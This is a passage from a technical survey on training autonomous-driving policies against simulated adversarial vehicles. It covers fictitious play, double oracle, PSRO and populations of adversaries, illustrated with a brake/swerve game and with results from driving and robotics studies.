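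Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the rate is $t^{-1/2}$ in all games. Daskalakis and Pan (2014), in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, disproved this for the case in which an adversary can choose how to break ties. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, gave a counterexample that does not rely on ties, a ten-action game whose gap shrinks no faster than $t^{-1/3}$. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, constructed a game for every whole number $k \geq 2$ with $(k+1)^2-5$ actions per player and a gap that shrinks as $t^{-1/k}$. With 20 actions ($k = 4$), halving the gap takes 16 times as many rounds.

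The slow convergence comes from the discrete steps. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) cites a proof by Christopher Harris that continuous-time fictitious play converges at a rate of $1/t$ in zero-sum games.

These games were designed to make convergence slow, and nobody knows whether driving resembles them. Each round needs a full phase of reinforcement learning, so a driving run has far too few rounds for the long-term convergence rate to matter much. In brake/swerve, most of the benefit comes early. From round 2 on, the worst case for the car's average strategy is never above 0.45, which is better than the worst case for either manoeuvre alone.

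### Why the driving side needs its own average

Sampling uniformly from an opponent buffer trains the driving policy against an average of past adversaries. This is only half of fictitious play and isn't enough on its own.

If the buffer has reached the equilibrium of seven tailgaters for every five blockers, always braking, always swerving and every mixture of the two have the same collision rate, 0.39. Training therefore doesn't favor any of them. If it ends at always braking, the logged collision rate is 0.39, which is the lowest worst-case rate any policy can have in this game. But the car's actual worst case is 0.6, the collision rate when a car that always brakes meets a tailgater. If training ends at always swerving, the actual worst case is 0.8.

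The same is true in every row of the table above, where the newest driving policy always brakes or always swerves. Only the average of the driving policies is robust, and a developer who deploys the last checkpoint discards that average.

The last checkpoint is a better choice if a single robust manoeuvre exists, such as the gentle slowdown. After two rounds the adversary has tailgated once and blocked once. The slowdown is the best response to an even split of these attacks, so fictitious play picks it in round 3. Since no equilibrium uses any other manoeuvre, Robinson's theorem implies that the slowdown's share of all rounds goes to one.

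### Putting a mixture on the road

The simplest way to deploy an average is to keep all the saved driving policies and draw one at random for each trip. Only one network runs at a time, so the extra requirement is mainly storage. The randomness protects the car only as long as the adversary can't tell which policy it is facing. The same vehicle may encounter the car several times in a trip, and after the first encounter it can tell which policy was drawn. Drawing a new policy for every encounter fixes this, but the car then needs a rule for when an encounter begins.

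A single network can also learn to imitate the mixture, but it has to output probabilities for distinct manoeuvres. A network trained with squared error to predict the recorded action learns the weighted average of the policies' actions. Suppose one policy brakes at 6 m/s² and stays in its lane, while the other keeps its speed and moves 3.5 m sideways into the next lane. With weights of 7/12 and 5/12, the average action is to brake at 3.5 m/s² and move about 1.5 m sideways. The car is then slow enough for the tailgater to hit and far enough over the line to hit the blocker.

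Choosing a policy randomly at every time step is also wrong. For example, the braking policy might stay in the middle of its lane and then brake, while the swerving policy drifts to the edge of the lane and then swerves. If the car redraws its policy between the two steps, with the same probabilities of 7/12 and 5/12, 49% of episodes combine the first half of one manoeuvre with the second half of the other.

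Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver (2015), in *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games*, give the correct rule. Let $\pi$ and $\beta$ be two policies with weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ in the mixture, and let $x_\pi(u)$ be the probability that $\pi$ makes all the choices needed to reach situation $u$. In situation $u$, the combined policy should choose its actions with probabilities

$$\mu(u)=\frac{\lambda_1x_\pi(u)\,\pi(u)+\lambda_2x_\beta(u)\,\beta(u)}{\lambda_1x_\pi(u)+\lambda_2x_\beta(u)} .$$

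The braking policy never drifts to the edge of the lane, so its weight there is zero, and a car at the edge always swerves. Nobody has to compute these weights if the training data consists of whole episodes, each driven by one policy, because each policy then supplies examples of a situation as often as it reaches that situation. The network's input needs to include what the car has done so far. Otherwise, when both policies can lead to the same input, the network will choose randomly between them again and may switch manoeuvres halfway.

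Mixing can also lead to more collisions than a fixed policy when other drivers aren't trying to cause a crash. Suppose 30% of the dangerous vehicles on a real road tailgate and 70% block. Always braking then gives a collision rate of 0.25, while the equilibrium mixture still gives 0.39. A developer who trusts the 30% figure should deploy the braking policy. The mixture protects against that figure being wrong, or against drivers who learn how the car behaves and exploit it.

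### Learning both averages from play

Fictitious play on a table computes exact best responses and exact averages. *Fictitious self-play*, the method of Heinrich and colleagues, replaces both with machine learning. Each side has two policies, a best response and an average. With a car and an adversary, it works like this:

1. At the start of an episode, each side picks one of its two policies and keeps it until the end.
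2. Each side stores what it observed, what it did and what reward it received. It also keeps a separate record of its own behaviour.
3. Reinforcement learning on the first store trains the best response to the *other* side's average.
4. Supervised learning on the second store trains a model of the side's *own* average behaviour.
5. The process repeats, and the final product is the average policy.

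Averaging also reduces non-stationarity. In round 20, the newest behaviour makes up a twentieth of the opponent's average, so the learner's task hardly changes from one round to the next. Heinrich and colleagues prove that, in two-player zero-sum games, a policy that was an exact best response before the update falls short of the best response afterwards by at most the new behaviour's weight times the range of possible payoffs. Collision rates in brake/swerve range from 0.1 to 0.8, so in round 20 the shortfall is at most 0.7/20, or 3.5 percentage points. A short training phase may be enough to close it. The best responses can be approximate as long as their errors shrink to zero over time.

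Heinrich and colleagues also describe an exact version that goes through every state of the game in each round. Its computation per round grows in proportion to the number of states, whereas a table of the game's complete plans usually has exponentially many entries. A traffic simulator with continuous positions and speeds has too many states to go through even once, so driving would need the sampled version. In Heinrich and colleagues' tests on poker games, both versions approached an equilibrium.

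Heinrich and Silver (2016) combined the method with deep neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* and called the result neural fictitious self-play. In Leduc poker, a small simplified game, it approached an equilibrium while common reinforcement learning methods diverged. In Limit Texas Hold'em, a variant that people play, it came close to the performance of the strongest programs of the time, which relied on a lot of expert poker knowledge. Poker suits the method well because the cards are hidden and a predictable player loses money. A car can often detect which attack is coming, and then it has less need for a mixture of strategies.

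The record of a side's own behaviour has to cover the whole run. If new entries replace the oldest, the average covers only recent rounds and can follow the cycle again. Reservoir sampling avoids this. Once a store of 100,000 entries is full, the $n$-th new entry is stored with probability $100{,}000/n$ and replaces a random old one. Every entry so far is then equally likely to be in the store.

### Double oracle

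Fictitious play gives every past policy the same weight, including weak ones from the first rounds. The *double oracle* method calculates the weights instead. In 2003, McMahan, Gordon and Blum, in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, developed it for a robot that plans a path while an adversary decides where to place sensors. Both sides have far too many options to list, but finding the best path against a known placement is easy. An *oracle* here is any procedure that returns a best response. The method works as follows:

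1. Start with a short list of policies for each side.
2. Measure the result of every pairing and compute the equilibrium of the game restricted to the two lists.
3. Find each side's best response to the other's equilibrium mixture, choosing from all possible policies.
4. Add the new policies to the lists and go back to step 2. Stop when neither side can improve.

On brake/swerve it finishes almost at once:

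| Car's list | Adversary's list | Equilibrium of the lists | Collision rate | Added next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brake | Tailgate | Brake, tailgate | 0.6 | Swerve |
| Brake, swerve | Tailgate | Swerve, tailgate | 0.1 | Block |
| Brake, swerve | Tailgate, block | Brake 7/12, tailgate 7/12 | 0.39 | Nothing |

If the gentle slowdown is available, it is the best response to the last mixture, so it joins the car's list and replaces the policies already there. The result is exact, whereas fictitious play keeps oscillating around it. In the robot problem, McMahan and colleagues found that their algorithms were at least ten times faster than solving the full game directly by linear programming.

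In the second row of the table, a car that always swerves looks excellent, with a rate of 0.1, because the adversary's list doesn't yet contain the attack that beats it. Until the method stops, the equilibrium of the lists guarantees nothing about attacks outside them. Stopping may take a very long time, since in games with many steps the number of rounds grows exponentially with the size of the game in the worst case.

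### Policy-space response oracles

Double oracle is an example of *policy-space response oracles*, or PSRO, when the policies are neural networks and the oracle is reinforcement learning. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) start each side with one policy that acts at random and add one trained policy per side in every round. The other side's mixture is frozen while a new policy trains, so the learner faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem that any standard algorithm can handle.

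PSRO leaves open which mixture of saved opponents to train against. A *meta-solver* makes this choice from the table of results, and several methods differ only in the rule it follows:

| Mixture of saved opponents | Resulting method |
| --- | --- |
| Newest one only | Plain alternating training |
| All equally | Fictitious play |
| Equilibrium of the results table | Double oracle |

A team that already builds a cross-play matrix to diagnose its training therefore has most of PSRO in place. It still needs to compute an equilibrium from the matrix after each round, train the next policies against that equilibrium, and deploy the driving side's mixture.

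Filling in the matrix is also the main source of extra computation. With one new policy per side, round 20 adds 39 pairings, which take about 98 hours of simulated driving at 1,000 episodes of 9 seconds each. Fewer episodes may be enough. Suppose 100 episodes of a braking car against a tailgater give a collision rate of 0.55 instead of the true 0.6, an error of about one standard error. The computed mixture then brakes 61% of the time instead of 58%, and its true worst-case collision rate is 0.40 instead of 0.39. Extra players are a bigger problem, because each one adds a dimension to the matrix. Two sides with 20 policies each have 400 pairings, but a car and three separately trained attackers with 20 policies each have 160,000 combinations.

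Training the policies also takes a lot of computation, and researchers are still trying to reduce it, for example in *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026). An imperfect oracle also makes the stopping rule unreliable. If the adversary's training gets stuck and finds no new attack, PSRO stops as though it had reached an equilibrium. The result therefore needs to be checked against a fresh adversary, just as in the plain loop.

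### A realism penalty can leave the game effectively zero-sum

Robinson's theorem requires a zero-sum game, but driving adversaries often get rewards unrelated to the car's loss. A common example is a penalty for unrealistic driving. Whether the theorem still applies depends on what the penalty measures.

Let $C_{ij}$ be the collision rate of driving policy $i$ against adversary $j$. The car wants to make it small. The adversary gets $C_{ij}-\lambda\rho_j$, where $\rho_j$ measures how unrealistic adversary $j$ is and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The game isn't zero-sum, because the car doesn't care about $\rho_j$. Compare it with a second game in which the adversary still gets

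$$G_{ij}=C_{ij}-\lambda\rho_j$$

and the car tries to make this same number small, so that the second game *is* zero-sum. The adversary's payoffs are identical in the two games, and so are its best responses. For the car, take any mixture that uses adversary $j$ with probability $y_j$:

$$\sum_j y_jG_{ij}=\sum_j y_jC_{ij}-\lambda\sum_j y_j\rho_j .$$

The last term doesn't contain $i$, so it shifts the score of every driving policy by the same amount, and the car's best response is also the same in both games. Fictitious play uses only best responses, so it makes the same choices in both games, and Robinson's theorem guarantees that it converges. The same argument works with the roles reversed for a reward that depends only on the car's own behaviour, such as a bonus for comfort.

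The penalty does change *where* play converges. If the adversary loses 0.1 of reward whenever it tailgates, it still tailgates 7/12 of the time at the new equilibrium, but the car brakes 2/3 of the time instead of 7/12. The car's collision rate is now 0.43 against a tailgater and 0.33 against a blocker. The car has given up some protection against tailgating, the attack penalized as unrealistic, which is sensible only if tailgating really is less common than blocking.

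The argument also requires $\rho_j$ to be the same whichever driving policy the adversary meets. This holds for an attacker that follows a fixed path, because the path determines how hard it brakes. A reactive attacker may brake hard only when the car swerves, so its penalty also depends on the driving policy. Recording each adversary's total penalty for every pairing in the cross-play matrix would show whether it stays roughly constant down each column.

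### Fault, and Shapley's example

Some rewards depend on the interaction by design. A developer may want the adversary to earn nothing for a crash that is its own fault, so that it doesn't learn to ram the car. Fault depends on how both vehicles move.

In brake/swerve, this doesn't hurt convergence. If the adversary gets no reward for rear-ending a braking car, blocking is its better choice whatever the car does, so the car learns to brake and play settles there. Berger credits Koichi Miyasawa with proving in 1961, under a particular tie-breaking rule, that fictitious play converges in two-player games with two actions each, even if they aren't zero-sum. The trained car still has a collision rate of 0.6 against a real tailgater, though the other driver would be at fault.

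With three actions each, the guarantee disappears. In 1964, Shapley, in *Some Topics in Two-Person Games*, gave an example that translates easily into a rule about fault. The driving story here is invented, while the payoffs are his. The car has three manoeuvres and the adversary three attacks:

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manoeuvre 1 | Crash, car at fault | No crash | Crash, adversary at fault |
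| Manoeuvre 2 | Crash, adversary at fault | Crash, car at fault | No crash |
| Manoeuvre 3 | No crash | Crash, adversary at fault | Crash, car at fault |

The car gets 1 for avoiding a crash and 0 otherwise. If the adversary got 1 for every crash, the two payoffs would always add up to 1. Subtracting a constant makes that game zero-sum, so fictitious play would converge to equal use of all three actions. Under the fault rule, the adversary gets 1 only when the car is at fault. Equal use of all three actions is still the only equilibrium, but fictitious play does not converge to it.

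The adversary starts with attack 1 and the car with manoeuvre 1. Attack 1 makes manoeuvre 1 crash, so the adversary keeps it, and the car eventually switches to manoeuvre 3, which is safe against attack 1. After a while the adversary switches to attack 3, which makes manoeuvre 3 crash. The car then switches to manoeuvre 2, the adversary to attack 2, the car to manoeuvre 1 and the adversary back to attack 1.

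Play in brake/swerve also cycled, but the repeated block of choices always had the same length, so its effect on the average faded. In Shapley's game, each run of identical choices is eventually about 1.47 times as long as the one before, and a full cycle through the six pairings takes almost ten times as long as the previous cycle. Because new play never becomes small compared with old play, each action's share of all rounds keeps swinging between about 13% and 59%. When one of the car's manoeuvres is down to 13%, the attack that only this manoeuvre avoids would cause a crash in 87% of episodes, compared with 67% under the equal mixture.

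Shapley's proof doesn't depend on how ties are broken or on the exact payoffs, and with small changes it covers players who move in turn. He suggests that fictitious play can fail only in a game with elements of both competition and coordination. The fault rule adds an element of coordination, since a crash that is the adversary's fault is bad for both sides.

One way to restore the zero-sum structure is to apply the same rule to the car and stop penalising it for crashes that aren't its fault. But then training doesn't teach the car to avoid being hit from behind. Another way is to leave fault out of the rewards and put hard limits on the adversary's motion.

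A long memory can be a disadvantage when the two sides' interests partly agree. Foster and Young (1996), in *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games*, found games in which both players want to coordinate but fictitious play never leads them to do so. Learning rules that eventually forget old actions and include small random changes succeeded in the long run. Averaging over the whole history is therefore a remedy when interests are opposed, and it needs testing again whenever the rewards give the adversary and the car a shared interest.

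### Evidence from driving

Ma and colleagues ran the closest test in driving, using neural fictitious self-play to train against the average of the opponent's past behaviour. Their one successful version also included the bonus for mild disturbances, so we can't attribute its success to averaging alone. Their road also had no other vehicles.

A limited search found no study that runs fictitious self-play or PSRO against adversarial traffic, but several studies use parts of these methods. *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving* trained two adversaries against frozen driving policies, one rewarded for collisions and the other for making the car leave the road. Both could be added directly to the adversary's list of policies in PSRO, but the study doesn't compute a mixture.

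*Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) gives up the zero-sum structure so that its adversary concentrates on causing collisions. It reports a clear gain in robustness against several kinds of perturbation, though again without adversarial vehicles. Because the two sides' rewards aren't opposite, Robinson's guarantee wouldn't automatically apply if fictitious play were added to such a method.

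More recently, *DriveZero* (2026) tested ordinary self-play, in which a policy trains among copies of itself. One policy controlled the car and up to ten surrounding vehicles, while rules controlled some others. Four self-play versions averaged between 92.2 and 93.1 points over six closed-loop tests. Training a single car in the same simulator worked about as well with half as many updates. The surrounding copies were trying to drive well, so the result is little evidence about robustness to attack. It does show that training with a learned opponent isn't automatically better than training in ordinary traffic.

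## Training against several adversaries at once

An opponent buffer and PSRO build variety over many rounds by saving one adversary after another. A developer can instead start with several adversaries and train them alongside the driving policy. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, motivate this with a robot that has to walk east while an adversary controls the wind. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to push back against it and may lose its balance when the wind stops. With one adversary for each wind direction, the robot has to learn a walk that copes with both.

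Unlike stored checkpoints, these adversaries keep learning, so they can adapt when the driving policy improves. But the group doesn't store old attacks, so if every adversary stops using one that no longer works, the driving policy can still forget how to handle it.

### The algorithm

In driving, the version used by Vinitsky and colleagues would look like this:

1. Create $n$ adversaries with different random starting weights.
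2. For each episode, draw one of them at random to control the attacking vehicle.
3. After a batch of episodes, update each adversary using only the episodes it took part in.
4. Update the driving policy using all the episodes, then go back to step 2.

Each episode still has only one adversary, so the adversaries can't box the car in together. The method also works when the policies are trained in turn, if every adversary trains against the same frozen driving policy before the driving policy trains against all of them.

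The main drawback of training against $n$ adversaries is that each one learns from only one episode in $n$, while the driving policy learns from every episode. Vinitsky and colleagues collect 100,000 simulation steps per update, so each of their five adversaries gets about 20,000. Their training takes no longer than with one adversary, because the computer can process the whole group together.

Training against a group of adversaries also makes the driving policy's task change more slowly, as averaging over past opponents does. If one of 25 adversaries learns a new attack, only 4% of the episodes change.

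### Why the adversaries can end up identical

If every adversary finds the attack that hurts the current driving policy most, a group is no different from a single adversary:

$$\min_{\psi_1,\dots,\psi_n}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}J(\theta,\psi_i)=\min_{\psi}J(\theta,\psi).$$

The two sides are equal because all $n$ adversaries can choose the same worst attack. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (Dong, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) proves the corresponding result for training against the worst member of a group. The researchers conclude that a group helps with the search for a solution but doesn't change the solution itself.

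In the brake/swerve game, five adversaries that play exact best responses all switch attacks at the same time, so the cycle continues. Training against several adversaries helps only if they find different attacks and keep them. Neural networks may do this because they get stuck in local optima. An adversary that tailgates well can improve by tailgating slightly better, whereas learning to block might first make it less dangerous.

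Even training against a varied group of adversaries doesn't guarantee a robust car. If the car can't tell which attack is coming, it still learns whichever manoeuvre has the lowest average collision rate, as it does in joint training on saved adversaries. The training is much more effective if a single manoeuvre, such as the gentle slowdown, works against every attack.

In each iteration, Dong and colleagues test all ten adversaries against the current policy and update only the three most dangerous. They then test all ten again and train the policy against the three that are now most dangerous.

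In a small example of this rule, the car faces one tailgater and one blocker, and only the more dangerous of the two counts. If the car starts out always braking, it trains against the tailgater and begins to brake less often. Once its braking probability falls below 7/12, the blocker becomes more dangerous and the car brakes more again. With steps of 0.05, the probability ends up alternating between 0.55 and 0.60, close to the equilibrium. If the car instead learned a full best response each time, it would still alternate between always braking and always swerving, even against two adversaries that never change.

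Updating only the worst adversaries may also keep the group varied. While the car mostly brakes, training updates only the tailgater, so the blocker keeps its blocking behavior. If both trained against a braking car, both might become tailgaters.

### ARC

The early evidence from driving comes from Kuutti and colleagues, who studied car-following. Their driving policy started as a small network that imitated a commercial simulator's default driver, which aims for a two-second headway. They trained five adversaries against this original policy for 2,500 episodes. They then trained the driving policy and its adversaries together for 2,500 more, using 1, 5, 10, 25 or 50 adversaries, each in its own simulation. Every simulation updated one shared driving policy, while each adversary learned only from its own simulation.

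The driving policy has no reward of its own. Both sides learn from the adversary's loss,

$$L_A=-\log\pi_A(a\mid s)\,\hat A(s,a)-\beta H .$$

Here $\pi_A(a\mid s)$ is the probability density the adversary assigns to acceleration $a$ in state $s$. The advantage $\hat A$ estimates how much better that acceleration turned out than the adversary's average choice. $H$, weighted by $\beta$, measures how random the adversary's choices are. The adversary is trained to minimize this loss and the driving policy to maximize it. During this joint training the adversary also observes the car's pedal command, so the gradient can pass through the adversary's network into the driving policy's.

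On its own, this loss gives the driving policy no reason to drive normally. Kuutti and colleagues therefore add a *distillation* term, which penalises any difference from what the original policy would have done in the same state. The driving policy minimises

$$L_D=-L_A+\lambda\,\lvert a_D-a_0\rvert ,$$

where $a_D$ is its pedal command, $a_0$ is the original policy's command, and $\lambda$ is 50,000.

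They tested each finished policy in ordinary traffic and against five fresh adversaries, each of which trained for 2,500 episodes against the frozen policy. The collision counts against fresh adversaries are averages over the five:

| Training | Episodes per adversary | Collisions with a fresh adversary | Episodes until first collision | Mean headway in ordinary traffic (s) | Collisions in ordinary traffic |
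| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original policy | – | 800 | 245 | 1.99 | 0 |
| One fixed adversary, no distillation | 2,500 | 0 | – | 21.08 | 0 |
| One fixed adversary | 2,500 | 2,490 | 3 | 3.30 | 55 |
| 1 learning adversary | 2,500 | 1,150 | 16 | 2.02 | 0 |
| 5 learning adversaries | 500 | 456 | 538 | 1.99 | 0 |
| 10 learning adversaries | 250 | 224 | 532 | 1.99 | 0 |
| 25 learning adversaries | 100 | 78 | 1,146 | 1.99 | 0 |
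| 50 learning adversaries | 50 | 320 | 775 | 1.99 | 0 |

The policy with no distillation has the best collision record, but only because it stays an average of 585 m behind the car in front. The policy with distillation and the same fixed adversary crashes in almost every episode against a fresh adversary and 55 times in ordinary traffic.

The shared loss may be part of the cause, because the driving policy can raise it by producing pedal commands that make this particular adversary less likely to choose a harmful acceleration. These commands may not have the same effect on other adversaries, and they can't directly affect the fresh ones, which don't observe the pedal command.

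When the single adversary is allowed to learn, collisions fall by more than half, to 1,150, but that is still worse than the original policy's 800. In ordinary traffic, the car never crashes and its mean headway is almost unchanged, though its smallest headway falls from 1.74 to 1.55 seconds. A developer who tested the car only in ordinary traffic would therefore have missed that adversarial training had made it easier to attack.

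After training against 25 adversaries, the policy had 90% fewer collisions than the original policy, and its ordinary driving was almost unchanged. These collisions happened while the fresh adversaries were still learning, so the counts depend on both how quickly they found an attack and how well it worked. There were 78 collisions in all, and the first came after 1,146 episodes on average. From then on, the collision rate was roughly 6%, about twice the rate over the whole run.

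The result gets worse at 50 adversaries, probably because the total stays at 2,500 episodes and each adversary gets only 50. Kuutti and colleagues suggest that this is too few for the driving policy to learn to counter each one. *DiffFP* (2025) describes the same problem for population methods in general, where a limited budget cuts the training of each best response short and fills the population with under-trained policies. Random variation between training runs could also explain the result. The five fresh adversaries all attack the same finished policy, so their average doesn't show how much the result would change if the driving policy were retrained.

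The improvement from 1 to 25 adversaries has several possible causes. The driving policy meets more kinds of attack at once, its task changes more slowly, and each adversary has had less time to become strong. Training against one adversary that learns 25 times more slowly would test whether the slower change matters. Starting all 25 adversaries from the same weights would help test whether the variety of attacks matters. Kuutti and colleagues pre-trained only five adversaries, so some of the 25 may have started with identical weights.

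The finished policies also weren't tested against adversaries from earlier in training, so the table doesn't show whether cycling or forgetting caused the poor result with one adversary. The car only accelerates and brakes, and the only danger is the vehicle in front, so a longer gap helps against every attack. Learning to handle one attack is therefore unlikely to make the car worse at handling another, which makes forgetting or overfitting a more likely cause than cycling. The benefit of training against a group of adversaries could be larger or smaller on a road where cars can also cut in and a longer gap gives them room to do so.

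### Groups of adversaries in robotics

Vinitsky and colleagues tested the method on three simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged "half-cheetah" and a four-legged "ant". The adversary adds its own commands to the robot's, limited to a quarter of the robot's maximum. The team trained policies with zero, one, three or five adversaries, using ten random seeds for each.

Vinitsky and colleagues first swapped adversaries between seeds. Policies trained with a single adversary did well against that adversary and very badly against those from other seeds. Policies trained with three adversaries did well against almost all of them. This test is like a cross-play matrix between separate runs instead of between rounds, and it shows that a policy can finish training with a good score and still be severely overfit to its own adversary. They acknowledge that weak adversaries could also make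 the three-adversary policies look robust, so they tested the robots in changed conditions as well.

For this they altered the friction of individual body parts and the floor, which none of the policies had practised with. They compared the groups with *domain randomisation*, where a designer chooses which physical properties to vary and each training episode draws them at random. Here those properties were overall friction and the mass of the torso. The average rewards were:

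| Robot | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Domain randomisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| Half-cheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

Training with a group of adversaries clearly beats training with one on the hopper, has a smaller advantage on the half-cheetah, and makes almost no difference on the ant. The hopper results also varied widely between tests. In five of the eight, the policy trained with three adversaries scored over 2,000 and beat domain randomisation. In the other three, it scored about 600, barely above the policy trained with no adversary, while domain randomisation scored nearly 1,700. The adversaries evidently didn't give the policy the training those three tests required.

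Domain randomisation failed on the half-cheetah because the designer's friction range, 0.1 to 0.9, led the policy to specialise in slippery ground at the expense of everything else. With a range of 0.5 to 1.5, domain randomisation was the most robust method. The equivalent in driving would be to vary the speeds and reaction times of ordinary traffic, which works well if the designer picks the right properties and ranges. Training against a group of adversaries depends less on this choice, but the designer must still set limits on what an adversary may do.

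Dong and colleagues supply the test that Vinitsky and colleagues lack, with fresh adversaries trained against each frozen policy. Their adversaries push on chosen points of the robot's body, as in Pinto and colleagues' work. They trained ten adversaries at once and compared Vinitsky and colleagues' uniform sampling with their own worst-three rule. Scores against fresh adversaries, on a scale where higher is better, were:

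| Robot | No adversary | One | Ten, sampled uniformly | Ten, worst three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Two-legged walker | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.68 |

With the learning algorithm TRPO, the worst-three rule performs best on all three robots, while uniform sampling clearly beats a single adversary only on the hopper. Dong and colleagues repeated the comparison with PPO, another common algorithm. On the hopper, a single adversary then did as well as the worst-three rule (0.88 against 0.87), and uniform sampling fell to 0.68. The worst-three rule still performed best on the other two robots. The advantage of using several adversaries therefore depends on the learning algorithm as well as on the number of adversaries.

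Dong and colleagues also updated all ten adversaries on the hopper, and the score fell from 0.84 to 0.63. The resulting policy couldn't cope with the worst adversary in its own training group. This fits the idea that updating all the adversaries makes them too similar, but they didn't measure how similar the attacks were.

A more recent robotics paper, *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026), also trains an adversary against each frozen policy for its final test. It compares complete training methods, so its results provide little evidence about how many adversaries to use.

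### How many adversaries are enough

In the brake/swerve game, one adversary that tailgates and one that blocks are enough to measure any car's worst case exactly, but a hundred that all tailgate are not. The number of adversaries needed depends on how many different attacks are the worst one for at least one driving policy, and on how likely training is to find each of them.

Dong and colleagues' second theorem deals with the chance of finding an attack. Suppose the adversaries are fixed and independent random draws, and each has probability $p$ of being close to the worst attack on a given policy. The chance that at least one of $m$ adversaries is close is

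$$1-(1-p)^m .$$

If one draw in five is close enough, 14 adversaries give a 95% chance that at least one will be. If only one in 20 is close enough, the same chance requires 59 adversaries, and if one in 100 is, it requires 299. Split evenly among 59 adversaries, ARC's budget of 2,500 episodes would give each about 42. Random starts alone are therefore a poor way to find rare attacks.

Dong and colleagues' first theorem is about deliberately chosen adversaries. If a set of adversaries covers all possible ones to within an error $\varepsilon$, its worst member is within $\varepsilon$ of the true worst case. They say that this takes a number of adversaries proportional to $1/\varepsilon$. But the theorem's bound is a minimum size for such a set, so it doesn't show that this many are enough.

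Czarnecki and colleagues analyze the structure of the game. Their populations consist of saved strategies, replaced one at a time, so their results concern the variety of opponents a learner must face at once, whether or not those opponents are also learning. In their simplest model, a game has layers of skill. Every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, and cycles occur only within a layer.

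Suppose rock, paper and scissors form one layer of a larger game. If the training population contains only rock, paper counts as an improvement, and training can cycle. If it contains all three, only a strategy from a higher layer can beat them all. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that training keeps improving if the population is at least as large as each layer it has to pass through. The required size can shrink as skill increases, because the cycles get smaller near the top. A good starting policy, such as one learned by imitation, can skip the widest layers.

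Real games don't divide neatly into layers, so the paper uses *Nash clusters* instead. The first cluster contains the strategies used in the game's equilibrium. Removing those and finding the equilibrium of the remaining strategies gives the second cluster, and so on. If the population includes a whole cluster, any new strategy that beats every member of the population belongs to a better cluster.

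One experiment tested the effect of population size using about 1,000 sampled strategies per game. Small populations kept cycling. Above a critical size, training reached the strongest strategy in nearly all the games that people play. In the Disc game, an artificial game built around cycles, no population size was enough.

These results assume that both players choose from the same strategies, which a car and its attacker don't. They also depend on finding a strategy that beats the whole population. If a car can only brake or swerve and can't see the attack coming, it has no such strategy, and adding adversaries won't create one. Even in the games the theory covers, Czarnecki and colleagues say there is no simple way to know how large the population must be without searching the entire game.

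A developer can still measure the effect by increasing the number of adversaries in training until collisions with unseen adversaries stop falling. For a fair test, the amount of training per adversary has to stay constant. ARC would have needed 5,000 episodes at $n=50$, instead of 2,500, to keep 100 episodes per adversary. Vinitsky and colleagues' hopper experiment has the same limitation. They kept the total amount of training fixed while trying up to 11 adversaries, and the test reward peaked at three.

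### Rewarding different attacks

If chance doesn't produce enough variety, the adversaries' rewards can include a bonus for being different. One common form trains a classifier to guess which adversary is driving from the traffic state $s$. Adversary $i$ then receives

$$r_i=-r+\beta\left[\log q(i\mid s)+\log n\right],$$

where $r$ is the driving policy's reward, $q(i\mid s)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to adversary $i$, and $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. With five adversaries, the term in brackets is zero if the classifier can only guess, and $\log 5\approx1.6$ if it is always certain and right.

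However, adversaries can be easy to tell apart for reasons that don't matter. Five tailgaters that each keep to a slightly different speed would earn the full bonus. If $\beta$ is too large, adversaries may even stop attacking and just behave in recognisable ways.

The developer can avoid rewarding harmless differences between adversaries by comparing their results against several saved driving policies, the same comparison that keeps near-copies out of an opponent buffer. A second tailgater would have nearly the same collision rates as the first, even if it drove at a different speed, so the developer could restart it from new random weights. This method needs some cross-play during training, but no classifier.

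The designer can also assign each adversary a type of attack. *AED* (2025) uses a language model to write rewards for different kinds of accident, including crashes during left and right lane changes and rear-end collisions. Rewards like these could make the adversaries in a group differ from the start. However, *AED* attacks fixed driving policies, so it doesn't test whether training a car against these adversaries makes it more robust.

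### Variety from one network

Vinitsky and colleagues leave open whether a single adversary with a random input could replace a group of adversaries. Two recent driving methods produce varied adversarial behavior from one network, but neither paper compares this with using a group of separate adversaries.

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* uses one generator that can propose many trajectories. The policy trained with its full method crashed in 32% of test episodes under the generator's own attacks, 30% under CAT's, 27% under SAGE's and 20% under rule-based attacks. There is no sign that the policy can handle only its own generator's attacks, but the other crash rates may be lower because those attacks are weaker.

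Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, use one network for both roles. Each training scene has 32 agents, and a number in the network's input sets whether each one drives normally or probes the others. A probing agent earns extra reward for making its three nearest neighbours less certain. The method measures uncertainty by running the network on the same situation five times, with random parts of the network switched off, and comparing the predicted values and action probabilities.

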